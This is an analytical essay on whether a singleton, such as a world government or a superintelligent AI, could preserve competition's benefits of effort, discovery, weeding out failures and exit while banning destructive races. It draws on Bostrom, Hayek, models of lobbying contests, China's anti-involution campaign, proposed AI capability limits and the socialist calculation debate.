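# Can a Singleton Keep the Benefits of Competition While Forbidding Destructive Races?

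## What a singleton is and what competition does

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and applied it to politics and the long-term future. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

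The definition covers much more than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. It needs no office or ruler. If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as the agency. The same goes for a moral code that requires its followers to favour other followers, once so many people obey it that joining is in the holdouts' interest. All these singletons can solve global coordination problems. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

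An arms race is the clearest example of such a problem. Each side's spending mainly cancels the other's, and both would gain from a binding limit that neither can impose alone. Contests like this are destructive races, and stopping them is the main attraction of a singleton. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi worries more broadly that competition can lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper lists three things that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defenders.

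A singleton is a less remote prospect than it was in 2005. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence might gain so large a lead that it became a de facto world government, if very rapid AI progress followed. The paper is a work in progress and does not estimate how likely this is. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also thought a singleton might be perpetually stable, so anything the world lost by forming one might be lost permanently.

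### The objection and Bostrom's reply

The objection goes back at least to Kant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts, he preferred a federation of free states to their merger under one power, and warned that universal monarchy would bring a "soulless despotism" that crushes "the germs of goodness". The encyclopedia also covers the political theorist Michael Walzer, who argues that human values are so diverse that they need "many avenues of pursuit, many agents in pursuit", and calls the dream of a single agent a delusion.

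The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes a more economic version of the argument. National governments now compete for investment, trade and productive workers, which limits how badly they can tax and regulate and rewards those that invent better policies. Its examples include nineteenth-century Britain and the Asian Tigers. A world government would face no such pressure and would have no other state to learn from. The paper also argues that a world government would be pointless unless it overrode local differences to impose common policies. This goes too far, because a singleton that banned arms races and little else would still serve a purpose. But every further problem that the singleton takes on does give it another reason to make places alike.

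Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a single well-aligned system is a single point of failure. If its values are subtly wrong, or if conditions go beyond those in its training, there is "no redundancy, no competitive pressure, and no distributed check". Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, likewise argues that aligning a singleton has to succeed on the first attempt. Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that better prediction would help, because deploying a powerful system creates situations with no precedent in its data, and people change their behaviour when they know it is being predicted.

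The paper is a position paper, though, and much of its evidence is closer to a case for a singleton. Its examples include pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high and trading programs that feed a stock-market crash, which show that many optimisers acting together can do harm. The paper also sets out the case for a singleton, which is that many actors can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock, and that one well-aligned system may be easier to make safe. It replies that even a single system has to act among people and institutions that respond to it.

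The strongest form of the objection applies even to a singleton that is kind, energetic and very clever. It would still choose among the options it could conceive, using one scheme of values, yet much of what people now prize in science, art and ways of living began as something that no authority of the day would have ordered. If the singleton missed something of this kind, nobody would notice, because the societies that might have found it would never have existed.

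Bostrom anticipated much of this, writing that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine acting as the singleton might enforce only certain background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. It might use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the ones that score best, to increase diversity inside its borders. A good singleton might also maintain "an internal ecology of different societies", partly to make up for the loss of the foreign rivals, examples and refuges that limit the damage when a single state goes wrong today.

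Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), a paper mainly about steering evolutionary pressures, argues that a singleton need not prohibit novelty and experiment, because it could always step in later if a development turned malignant. The paper also rejects a static "fossilized world" without experiment as undesirable in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt similarly holds that a world state must pool control of organised violence but need not pool control of culture, the economy or local politics.

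These claims are hard to fault as claims about what is possible, but they are heavily conditional. The machine uses evolutionary methods "if doing so would promote its ability to achieve its goals". The internal ecology belongs to a *good* singleton. The freedom to experiment depends on the singleton's power to end the experiment. A ruler who can always step in can be permissive, but the people living under that ruler know the permission can be withdrawn and may plan accordingly.

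The reply has precedents, because authorities often run contests among their subordinates. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, that governance often uses internal competition at smaller scales. But he adds that governments have usually faced competition themselves at larger scales, and a singleton by definition does not.

### Four things competition does

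Whether Bostrom's reply works depends on what people want competition for. This report separates four benefits: competition motivates effort, discovers what nobody knew, removes failures, and gives people somewhere else to go. This division is not established in economics. The nearest published list is probably in *Concepts of Competition* (Vickers 1995), which surveys how competition promotes productive efficiency and covers incentives inside organisations, selection between more and less efficient ones, and innovation. It leaves out having somewhere else to go. *Wincott Annual Lecture 2009* (Kay 2009) comes closer to including that benefit, since it describes markets as both a process of discovery and a mechanism for spreading political and economic power.

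Effort is the most familiar of the four. When two removal firms bid for the same house move, each trims its price and turns up on time because the customer could hire the other. Neither firm has to learn anything new for this to work. Other ways of tying reward to performance, such as bonuses, might have the same effect.

Competition is also a way to discover things that nobody knows in advance. When someone opens the first dumpling stall in a town, not even the stallholder knows whether the town wants dumplings, but after three months everybody does. The classic account is a 1968 lecture by the economist Friedrich Hayek, which appeared in English as Hayek (2002). Hayek starts by pointing out that holding a contest would be absurd if the organisers knew who would win. He argues that competition is worth its considerable disadvantages only where its results are unpredictable and, on the whole,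 different from anything that anyone could have aimed at. Much of the knowledge it uses is an ability to spot openings, which people could not write down and report to a government agency. They can use this ability only when they can learn from prices what others want and how urgently. Discovery therefore needs exploration, which means trying an option that now looks worse in order to learn whether it is better.

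Hayek also argued that, in the cases that matter, nobody can measure how much of the available knowledge competition discovers, because they would already need to know everything there was to discover. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not. Hayek thought the history of civilisation showed emphatically that the societies relying on competition discover more. That may be true of past societies, but they also differed in many other ways, and none of them was a singleton.

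Removing failures can raise average productivity even when nobody tries harder or learns anything. Suppose two bakeries have the same number of staff, and one makes 100 loaves per worker each day while the other makes 60, for an average of 80. If the second closes and its workers move to the first, where they also make 100 loaves each a day, the average rises to 100, although neither bakery has changed how it bakes. This requires somebody to be willing to let the second bakery close.

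The last is exit, the ability of people, money or projects to leave one place or provider for another. A patient who dislikes their dentist can register with a different one. The second dentist may be no better, and the patient may never move, but the possibility gives the first dentist a reason to be careful. The Cato Institute stresses exit between countries, or "foot voting". A single ballot almost never changes an election, but a family that emigrates changes which government it lives under, so it has good reason to inform itself before choosing.

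Exit also protects people if their government becomes a dictatorship, but under a singleton nobody could escape by moving abroad. Even a small yearly risk of dictatorship becomes large over time. In an example from the Cato Institute, a democratic world government has an illustrative 1 per cent risk of becoming a dictatorship each year. Its chance of staying democratic for a century is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so its chance of becoming a dictatorship is about 63 per cent. (The Cato Institute mistakenly gives the chance of dictatorship as 37 per cent.)

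### What would make managed competition genuine

Managed competition is rivalry in which an authority above the rivals, the overseer, decides who can enter and sets the rules, stakes and limits. Real contests can have oversight, as football does with referees and ordinary markets do with courts and safety inspectors. However, an overseer that nobody can challenge could easily stage something that looks like competition but serves none of its functions. Four conditions distinguish real competition from staged competition, and most of them follow from Hayek's argument.

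The rivals have to choose independently. If ten research teams take their plan from the same adviser, the overseer is running the same experiment ten times. Having ten teams helps only if they can try different things, including for reasons the overseer does not share.

Losses also have to be real. Hayek held that competition produces its benefits partly by disappointing people's expectations, and that a general policy of shielding groups from decline would destroy the market order. A project can close and its budget and premises pass to somebody else, while the people who worked on it keep a decent income. But the people running it must not expect a rescue, an expectation that economists call a soft budget constraint.

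Competition requires that entry be open to ideas the overseer did not approve. Hayek contrasted it with the example of a good that only people permitted by the authorities could produce. A singleton cannot fully meet this condition, since by definition it blocks anything that threatens its supremacy. It could partly meet it by turning entrants away only because they are dangerous, never because they look unpromising. But the overseer decides which entrants are dangerous, and an unfamiliar way of living can look both dangerous and unpromising.

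Finally, the overseer's prior opinion must not settle the result. A city council that announces an open competition for a statue after it has already picked the sculptor wastes the other entrants' work. This is probably the hardest condition to check from outside, because an overseer with excellent judgement and one with a closed mind could both produce a long run of winners they had favoured from the start. The informative cases are those in which something the overseer had thought inferior won and kept what it had won.

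The four functions depend on these conditions to different degrees, so a singleton might keep some benefits of competition and lose others. To motivate effort at a known task, it needs credible stakes and fair judging, and it could provide both even while approving every entrant in advance. Discovery requires more, because it suffers if the rivals think alike, if few can enter, or if the judge has already decided. A singleton might therefore be very good at getting known things done and poor at finding new ones. Another might fund thousands of odd experiments but never close any of them.

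The form of the singleton also matters. A world republic has a treasury that can fund prizes and voters who may resent closures. A singleton that consists of shared values may have neither, and its inhabitants could all try much the same things even if they were free to compete in every way.

A singleton could expand one kind of exit while removing another. The Cato Institute grants that a world government could open borders that nation-states now keep shut, though it doubts that one would. If it did, many people would have more places to move to than they have today. They would still be unable to choose the highest authority they live under, because a singleton, as LessWrong's *Singleton* puts it, "would remove choice between ruling systems".

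## Telling a destructive race from useful rivalry

A singleton that wants to end destructive races and keep useful rivalry has to tell them apart. The easiest contests to judge are those in which effort only changes who is likely to win. Economists often study these with a model Gordon Tullock published in 1980, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort and losers do not get their effort back.

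Suppose two equally able firms lobby for a licence worth 100. If a firm spends x and its rival spends y, the firm's expected gain is 100x/(x + y) − x. Extra spending raises its expected winnings at a rate of 100y/(x + y)², so it spends more until that rate falls to 1. If both firms do this, each spends 25. Together they have spent half the licence's value on lobbying, but each has the same even chance of winning it as if neither had spent anything.

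When n rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 100(n − 1)/n², so ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in all. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) derives this formula for scientists applying for a grant. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the wasted share of the prize as (n − 1)/n, so a large enough field wastes nearly the whole prize.

Now suppose an authority caps each of the two firms' spending at 10. Both spend 10, the odds stay even, and the waste falls from 50 to 20. Each firm's expected gain rises from 25 to 40. But a firm that secretly spent about 22 against its rival's 10 could expect to gain about 47, so somebody has to enforce the cap. The right cap also depends on the number of rivals. A cap of 10 would not affect ten rivals who were already spending 9 each, and the authority would have to lower it to 2 to bring their total waste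 down to 20.

An authority could also let luck play a larger part in the award, so that extra effort improves a firm's odds less. Under the payoffs given in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), the two firms waste the whole prize of 100 if the odds depend on the square of each firm's spending, but only 25 if they depend on the square root. Keeping bids sealed should help too. According to *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019), revealing early movers' efforts partway through raises total effort, because early movers spend more to discourage those who come later. Cutting the prize to 50 would halve the spending, but the firms would still waste half the prize. Admitting fewer rivals would also reduce waste, but it would shut out newcomers.

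All this assumes identical rivals. Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, restate their earlier finding that a cap can increase total spending and send the prize to someone who values it less. In their model, the higher spender always wins. Suppose one lobbyist values the prize at 100 and a weaker one values it at 40. Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist often stays out. On average, the stronger lobbyist spends 20 and the weaker one spends 8, and the weaker one wins a fifth of the time. A cap of 19 stops the stronger lobbyist from outbidding the weaker one, who now finds it worth competing every time. Both spend 19, so the total rises from 28 to 38, and the weaker lobbyist wins half the time. A cap of 10 would reduce the total to 20, but the weaker lobbyist would still win half the time.

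A cap can also attract new contestants. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* (Drazen, Limão and Stratmann, 2004) presents a model in which a fairly loose cap on contributions strengthens each lobby's bargaining position against the politician. Lobbying becomes more profitable, so more lobbies form, and total contributions may rise.

### When the effort is worth having

Lobbying is a convenient example because the model treats it as pure waste, but the effort scientists put into competing for grants is not all wasted. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* points out that the usual argument for replacing grant competitions with lotteries counts the effort saved and ignores what the effort produces. Scientists who apply for a grant also generate, refine and share ideas, and those ideas remain even if the application is rejected.

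Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100, and each unit of effort benefits outsiders by 1.5. Without a cap, the laboratories spend 50 in total and outsiders gain 75, so the contest's total value is 100 − 50 + 75 = 125. A cap of 10 per laboratory reduces that to 100 − 20 + 30 = 110, a loss of 15, whereas the same cap saved 30 in the lobbying contest. The cap helps only if each unit of effort benefits outsiders by less than 1. If the effort harms outsiders, as an arms race may, the cap helps even more than it did with lobbying.

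Rivals' support for a limit does not prove that their race is destructive. The laboratories would each gain 15 from the cap, just as the lobbying firms did, but outsiders would lose 45. Rivals can have the same reason to welcome a cartel as a truce in an arms race, so an overseer that relied on their testimony would approve both.

Some effort that looks wasted also provides information. Frankel and Kartik study signalling, in which people spend time or money to prove their ability, as when a worker earns a qualification that teaches nothing useful. In their labour market model, employers who can tell workers apart invest more sensibly in each. If workers differ enough, this benefit can outweigh the resources spent on signalling. An overseer that abolished a gruelling entrance exam might save candidates a year of study but put the wrong people in the jobs.

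### Competition that removes what people value

The races that worry Bostrom most can happen without any wasted effort. In his paper on human evolution, he imagines a future in which people can upload their minds by copying them from brains into computers. Uploads could find it more efficient to hand arithmetic, language and eventually personal decisions to specialised modules. Keeping a whole mind would be like knitting your own cardigans, and those who did so would gradually lose ground to more efficient competitors. The result might be a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

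In a second scenario the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, because humour, love, play and art no longer help anyone compete. Fast copying makes both outcomes easier to reach. An upload population might double in days, far faster than any economy could grow, and push average income down to the minimum needed to keep copying. People today can keep many habits that do not help them reproduce, and Bostrom thinks this may be a temporary result of slow human reproduction and fast economic growth. He does not predict either scenario, but argues that past progress gives no good reason to rule them out.

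Output could keep rising during a destructive race, so an overseer that looked only for wasted effort would miss it. To detect the race, the overseer would have to judge which minds are conscious and which lives are good, and no measure of productivity shows either.

Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds with lives worth living. This would reserve outsourcing for the work where it is most useful. A ban would be crude, because many tasks are best outsourced. Most mindless agents would need no restraint, since only those that threatened to crowd out worthwhile lives would be dangerous. Some could increase the resources available to everyone else.

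The paper gives three reasons why a free market might not do this by itself. Powerful agents might steal, or bend the law in their favour. The values of those who now care about worthwhile lives might drift. And each person who wants such lives to exist in the distant future has a reason to let others pay for them.

A single country could not solve the problem either, because taxing its most productive agents would make it fall behind countries that did not tax theirs. Selection would then resume among countries. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no competitor to fall behind. He also concedes that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

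Assadi is less sure that preventing destructive races takes a singleton. Assadi's example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than foraging did. Farmers tended to win fights over territory as a result, even though early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased, and almost everyone ended up farming without anyone having chosen it. A world government could prevent a repeat by banning practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. A strong advantage for defenders could also prevent one, because each community could ignore what its neighbours were doing without being conquered.

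The remaining possibility, strong coordination among independent parties, has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. The case shows that a higher authority need not impose a binding limit, although a fishing ground is far easier to watch than the world's weapons laboratories.

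Assadi uses these three conditions to set a minimum for the risk. If nothing else can stop competitive pressure, the chance of a future nobody chose is at least the chance that all three fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the minimum would be 12.5 per cent. A world government would make it possible to choose the future, but would not guarantee that anyone did.

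Assadi also allows for competition within a chosen future. Firms may compete for customers and politicians for votes, provided that somebody set up the contest for a purpose. That condition identifies who is in charge but does not separate good contests from bad ones, because a ruler can set up a ruinous contest on purpose and a useful market can develop unplanned.

### China's campaign against involution

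China is a current example of a strong state trying to separate destructive competition from useful competition. "Involution" is the popular Chinese term for competition that leaves everyone working harder for less, and the government applies it to ruinous price wars. Its campaign against them covers online platforms as well as manufacturing, including electric cars and solar panels. Although China has foreign rivals and so is not a singleton, its government has unusual power over domestic firms.

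Chinese law already prohibited selling below cost to drive out competitors, but it did not specify how to calculate cost. In September 2026 two national agencies issued a common method. *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (Yu, 2026) describes it as a way to decide when a manufacturer's low price is illegal dumping. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) explains that officials should use the firm's own cost for the product. If they cannot calculate that, they should use the industry average and allow some margin below it.

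*中国发布丨如何整治“内卷式”竞争？* (2026), a report on the state news site 中国网, describes the market regulator's further plans for 2026–30. The regulator intends to revise the Price Law, investigate the costs of firms that lead price wars, enforce pricing rules for online platforms, and inspect more products with suspiciously low prices. Its stated aim is to move firms from competing on price to competing on quality.

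The same regulator is supposed to protect useful competition. At a December 2026 briefing, which 新京报 covered in *“十五五”时期国家市场监管总局将系统谋划反垄断中长期落实举措* (2026), it promised to act against price-fixing, the division of markets between firms, and local governments that shut out firms from elsewhere. It reported 369 monopoly cases for 2021–25, along with 290 cases of officials abusing their powers to restrict competition. Some restrictions on competition therefore come from the state itself, whose local officials also compete with one another for promotion.

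Little published evidence shows whether the campaign has improved competition. By the end of August 2026 regulators had dealt with 29,000 cases of illegal cheap, substandard goods that year, 中国网 reports, but this figure measures only enforcement. Xinhua reports that factory-gate prices rose 0.4 per cent in August after falling 0.7 per cent in July, but the statistics bureau attributed the rise partly to demand from industrial upgrading. Even if the campaign had caused the whole rise, that would not show that competition had improved, because a cartel raises prices too. Better evidence would be that quality and innovation had improved while efficient newcomers kept gaining customers. An official quoted by Xinhua claimed progress but said that irrational competition remained prominent in some industries.

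In CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem*, Li Wei blames weak domestic demand more than excess production. If that is right, stopping price cuts would not fix the main cause and may leave factories with goods they cannot sell.

The cost rule also shows how a reasonable limit can catch the wrong firm. Suppose the average cost of making a panel is 100 and officials allow a margin of 10. A newcomer with a better process makes panels for 70 and sells them for 80. Its price is below the threshold of 90, so it looks like dumping unless the newcomer can prove its own cost. The regulator also plans to guide industry associations in writing standards for calculating costs. These associations know the industry well, but they are often dominated by established firms, which would have the most to lose from the newcomer.

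### Agreed limits on AI

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman also credit competition with driving progress and giving people choice, so they evidently want to restrain the race without ending it.

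The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, objected to the measure. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the companies' scores are not comparable. Kaplan also argued that a limit on initial training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding high-scoring outputs and may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score nearly the same on text prediction but score 127 and 142.5 on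 Anthropic's index of capability.

A similar problem arises in lobbying. Pastine and Pastine describe models in which a cap on direct donations changes neither the outcome nor the cost of lobbying, because lobbyists can switch to a less efficient channel that has no cap. With AI, a cap could make things worse if the uncapped method were also the riskier one.

Even talking about a common slowdown carries legal risk. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and that Altman replied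 that the work need not wait for one.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals restraining one another by private agreement, not to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking for regulation. This is a reasonable worry, because the capped laboratories in the earlier example also gained at outsiders' expense. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. A public authority could impose the limit on everyone without a private agreement. A singleton could do so easily, but it would still have to find out whether the limit was a good idea.

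### What the overseer has to know

To distinguish destructive races from useful rivalry well, an overseer needs to estimate how much the rivals' effort helps or harms outsiders, how much the rivals differ, and where they will redirect their effort once the overseer limits it. These estimates are feasible for a familiar contest such as lobbying but hardest for a new method, and Hayek argued that competition is most useful where nobody can predict its results.

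Suppose a parcel company starts delivering at night, and its established rivals complain that this has begun a race that will exhaust drivers. They may be right, but drivers might prefer the empty roads, and customers might like getting parcels before breakfast. The rivals hold the records that an overseer would want to see, and they also have the strongest motive to call night deliveries destructive. They could mislead the overseer without lying, by supplying accurate figures about tired drivers and omitting evidence of the benefits.

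The overseer's preferences can also distort the effect of a limit. Pastine and Pastine (2006), in *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying*, find that a cap on contributions always helps the lobbyist whose position the politician already prefers. That preference counts for more when rivals cannot spend more to overcome it. A cap that looks neutral could therefore entrench whatever the overseer favoured at the start.

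A charge on effort avoids some of these problems. In the earlier example of two firms lobbying for a licence worth 100, the authority could charge 1.5 for every 1 they spend. Each firm would again spend 10 on lobbying, so the waste would fall to 20, as it did under the cap. But each would also pay a charge of 15, leaving its expected gain at 25, the same as with no limit, so the firms would no longer profit from having their own contest declared destructive. A charge also lets a rival with an unusually promising method continue by paying, much as Bostrom's tax would let outsourcing continue where it was most valuable.

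Established firms could still lobby for a charge that fell only on a newcomer's method, and the authority would still need to know roughly how much harm the effort did. A charge is also unsuitable when one violation could be catastrophic, as with a pathogen that could start a pandemic. The authority needs outright bans for such dangers, but it could leave most other contests open and charge for the harm they do.

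## Whether a superintelligent planner needs competition to learn

Hayek thought a contest was pointless if its organisers already knew who would win, and a superintelligence might often know. In the socialist calculation debate, which began in 1920, economists argued over a related question, whether a planning authority could run an economy without markets. They had human officials in mind, so part of the debate has to be reopened for a superintelligence.

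### Prices without private owners

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people in a socialist state could still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods would have rates of exchange. But the state would own every mine, factory and machine, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. In Mises's example, planners considering a new railway may know that it would make transport cheaper, but they have to compare that saving with the labour, iron, coal and machinery the railway would use up. Without prices, they have no common unit for the comparison and can only guess.

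Mises allowed one theoretical exception, an economy in which nothing ever changed, which could keep repeating a sensible allocation inherited from a market. He also explained that state enterprises in his own day could keep proper accounts because they bought their inputs at prices set by the private firms around them, and that they copied improvements from private rivals at home and abroad. A singleton that planned the whole world's production would have no outside firms to provide prices or improvements to copy.

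The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that setting prices did not require private owners. A planning board could announce any prices, let managers and consumers respond, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Suppose the board prices steel at 40 a tonne. Factories ask for 120 tonnes but the mills offer only 80, so the board raises the price to 50, and both figures move to 100. The board has found the right price without learning why anybody wanted steel. Abba Lerner defended a similar scheme, and economists call the approach market socialism.

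Lange was answering a practical objection from Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who held that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that a planned economy would require. Under trial and error, the managers and consumers do the solving. In a 1967 essay Lange wrote that he would now simply reply "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. Soviet officials had heard a similar hope in 1962, when Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for planning, as the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recounts. (The economists Eric Maskin and Chenggang Xu give a different reason why market socialism fails, which is that the planner cannot commit itself to closing bad projects.)

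### Three problems of knowledge

Hayek's main answer to Lange and Lerner was that they had assumed the planner already had the relevant facts, when getting them is the hard part. He agreed in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that with all those facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But the facts are scattered among millions of people, and many are temporary and local. For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics sent to a central office would lump those steamers with all the others and leave out the detail that made the knowledge useful.

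Prices let people act on such knowledge without sending it anywhere. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users economise, although hardly any of them know about the mine. Hayek added that even a single mind with all the data would have to attach a number to each resource to show how scarce it was. He would have agreed with the subtitle of the Cosmos Institute's essay, "Even superintelligence needs a price". But that price could be a figure in the planner's own accounts, with no need for two firms to bid against each other for tin.

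In the 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek argued that economists usually start from a given list of scarce goods, when one of the facts competition has to discover is which things are goods at all. He conceded that an economy could produce more than any market does if someone could gather in one place all the knowledge that people had or could acquire, and enter it into a computer. But he objected that no known method could do this.

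The debate therefore treats three different problems as one: computing an allocation from known facts, collecting facts that somebody already has, and finding facts that do not exist until somebody acts.

More computing power removes most of the difficulty of computing an allocation. Lange admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and an economy full of AI agents would be more complex than the one he knew. But the planner needs only a good approximation, and Hayek did not think markets reached the ideal allocation either.

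Collecting facts depends partly on intelligence, since a clever planner can infer a great deal from a little evidence, but also on sensors, records and people's honesty. Someone who expects to lose their coal allowance if they report a full cellar has a reason to report a half-empty one. According to an essay on the website Human Progress, consumers under a planner may hoard or barter, so the planner's data become less reliable as people adapt to it. A superintelligence might detect most of this, but distance would still cause delays. A signal between Earth and Mars takes minutes, and some decisions cannot wait that long.

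Neither computing power nor surveillance can give a planner facts that do not exist yet. A planner that had read every diary in town still would not have known how the first dumpling stall would do. Minton argues in *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* that Hayek's main point is that exchange with real stakes creates the knowledge a planner would need, so a planner that replaced the exchange would never get it. A more intelligent planner can still make a better guess about how the stall would do, and the argument about superintelligence is mostly about how good such guesses could become.

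### The new case for planning

AI has revived the debate. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that it may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) modelled that suggestion in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. In their model, a headquarters works with two managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning local tastes. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. If the managers own the cafés, each could still get a share α of the uncoordinated value after a quarrel with headquarters, so they have more reason to make the effort.

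Central ownership is certain to do better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager working alone could get a fifth of the value, central ownership is certain to do better when coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. But if the manager's knowledge cannot be passed on, headquarters cannot use it to coordinate, and local ownership always does better, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this conclusion by turning know-how into data that headquarters can own.

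AI also lets headquarters process more cafés at once. If headquarters can process K of N cafés, λ has to exceed (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α still at a fifth, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can process only 50 of them, and about 1.2 if it can process all 100.

Most of the historical evidence comes from American shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

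This is decent evidence that computers help a headquarters collect facts and act on them, but weak evidence about planning a whole economy. Walmart buys at market prices and watches its rivals, as Mises said state enterprises do. The model also takes the value of a manager's effort as given, so it cannot show whether a central owner would be good at discovering that something new is valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may work better in periods of innovation and turbulence, and that unusual preferences may stay hard to predict.

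In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI could just as well decentralize decisions. Much of a franchise's know-how is in marketing and supply chains, which headquarters handles, while local staff follow a manual. A café owner with a powerful AI might therefore no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies. But the decentralization he describes depends on many people having access to powerful AI, and under a singleton they would have it only with the singleton's permission.

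The AI company Thinking Machines says that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty (Wall Street Journal report, quoted in DBx 2026 on the blog Cafe Hayek). This is a fair objection to today's systems. But knowledge that is hard to share today is not necessarily impossible to share, and AI is already good at picking up skills that people cannot put into words.

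Zou argues in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but that Hayek's argument still holds. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks the debate reopened because neither Mises nor Hayek had conclusively shown that planning was impossible in principle. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) tries to make their arguments rigorous with axioms and theorems, some of them in a form a computer can check. It doesn't settle the question for a superintelligence, because it covers only planners with human kinds of limits and explicitly excludes a deity. A superintelligence would be neither a planner with human limits nor a deity, and nobody knows which it would resemble more.

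### A smell recorder that nobody asked for

Suppose an inventor living under a superintelligent singleton thinks of a device nobody has ever asked for, a pocket recorder that captures smells and plays them back.

The singleton could test the idea without any real firms. It understands the chemistry and has detailed models of millions of households, including how people took to cameras and voice messages. It sets up 10,000 simulated ventures, each with its own design, price and advertising, and lets them compete for simulated customers. By evening it has a winning design. In a market, forty firms might each spend 5 million on the same search and thirty-nine might close, so society would pay 200 million for one good product.

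The simulation is worth using if it predicts better than human entrepreneurs, who also rely on imagined customers and whose ventures often fail. It matters little that nobody has a preference about smell recorders yet, because people can often predict things that don't exist yet. Farmers forecast next summer's harvest, and parents often know that a child who spits out olives will one day like them. Minton may be right that exchange creates new knowledge, but that doesn't mean nobody could have predicted what the exchange would show. If the singleton can predict it, running the forty firms to find out is wasteful.

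All 10,000 simulated ventures are selling to customers simulated by the same model. Suppose the model treats the recorder as a kind of camera for holiday souvenirs and implies that 2 per cent of households would keep one, but after a few years of real use the figure would be 20 per cent. Running more simulations would only make the singleton more confident in the 2 per cent. Forty real firms would also make many mistakes, but they would be selling to real customers, who could correct them.

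Perhaps a plumber buys a smell recorder as a joke, then uses it to send the smell of a drain to a more experienced colleague. Then a cook records a sauce at the moment it is ready. Recipes start to come with smells, and people who never wanted a recorder cannot follow them without one. A better survey would not have found this preference beforehand, because it formed as people used the device and watched others use it. Lange had noticed that the television industry likewise created the demand for sets, rather than demand creating the industry.

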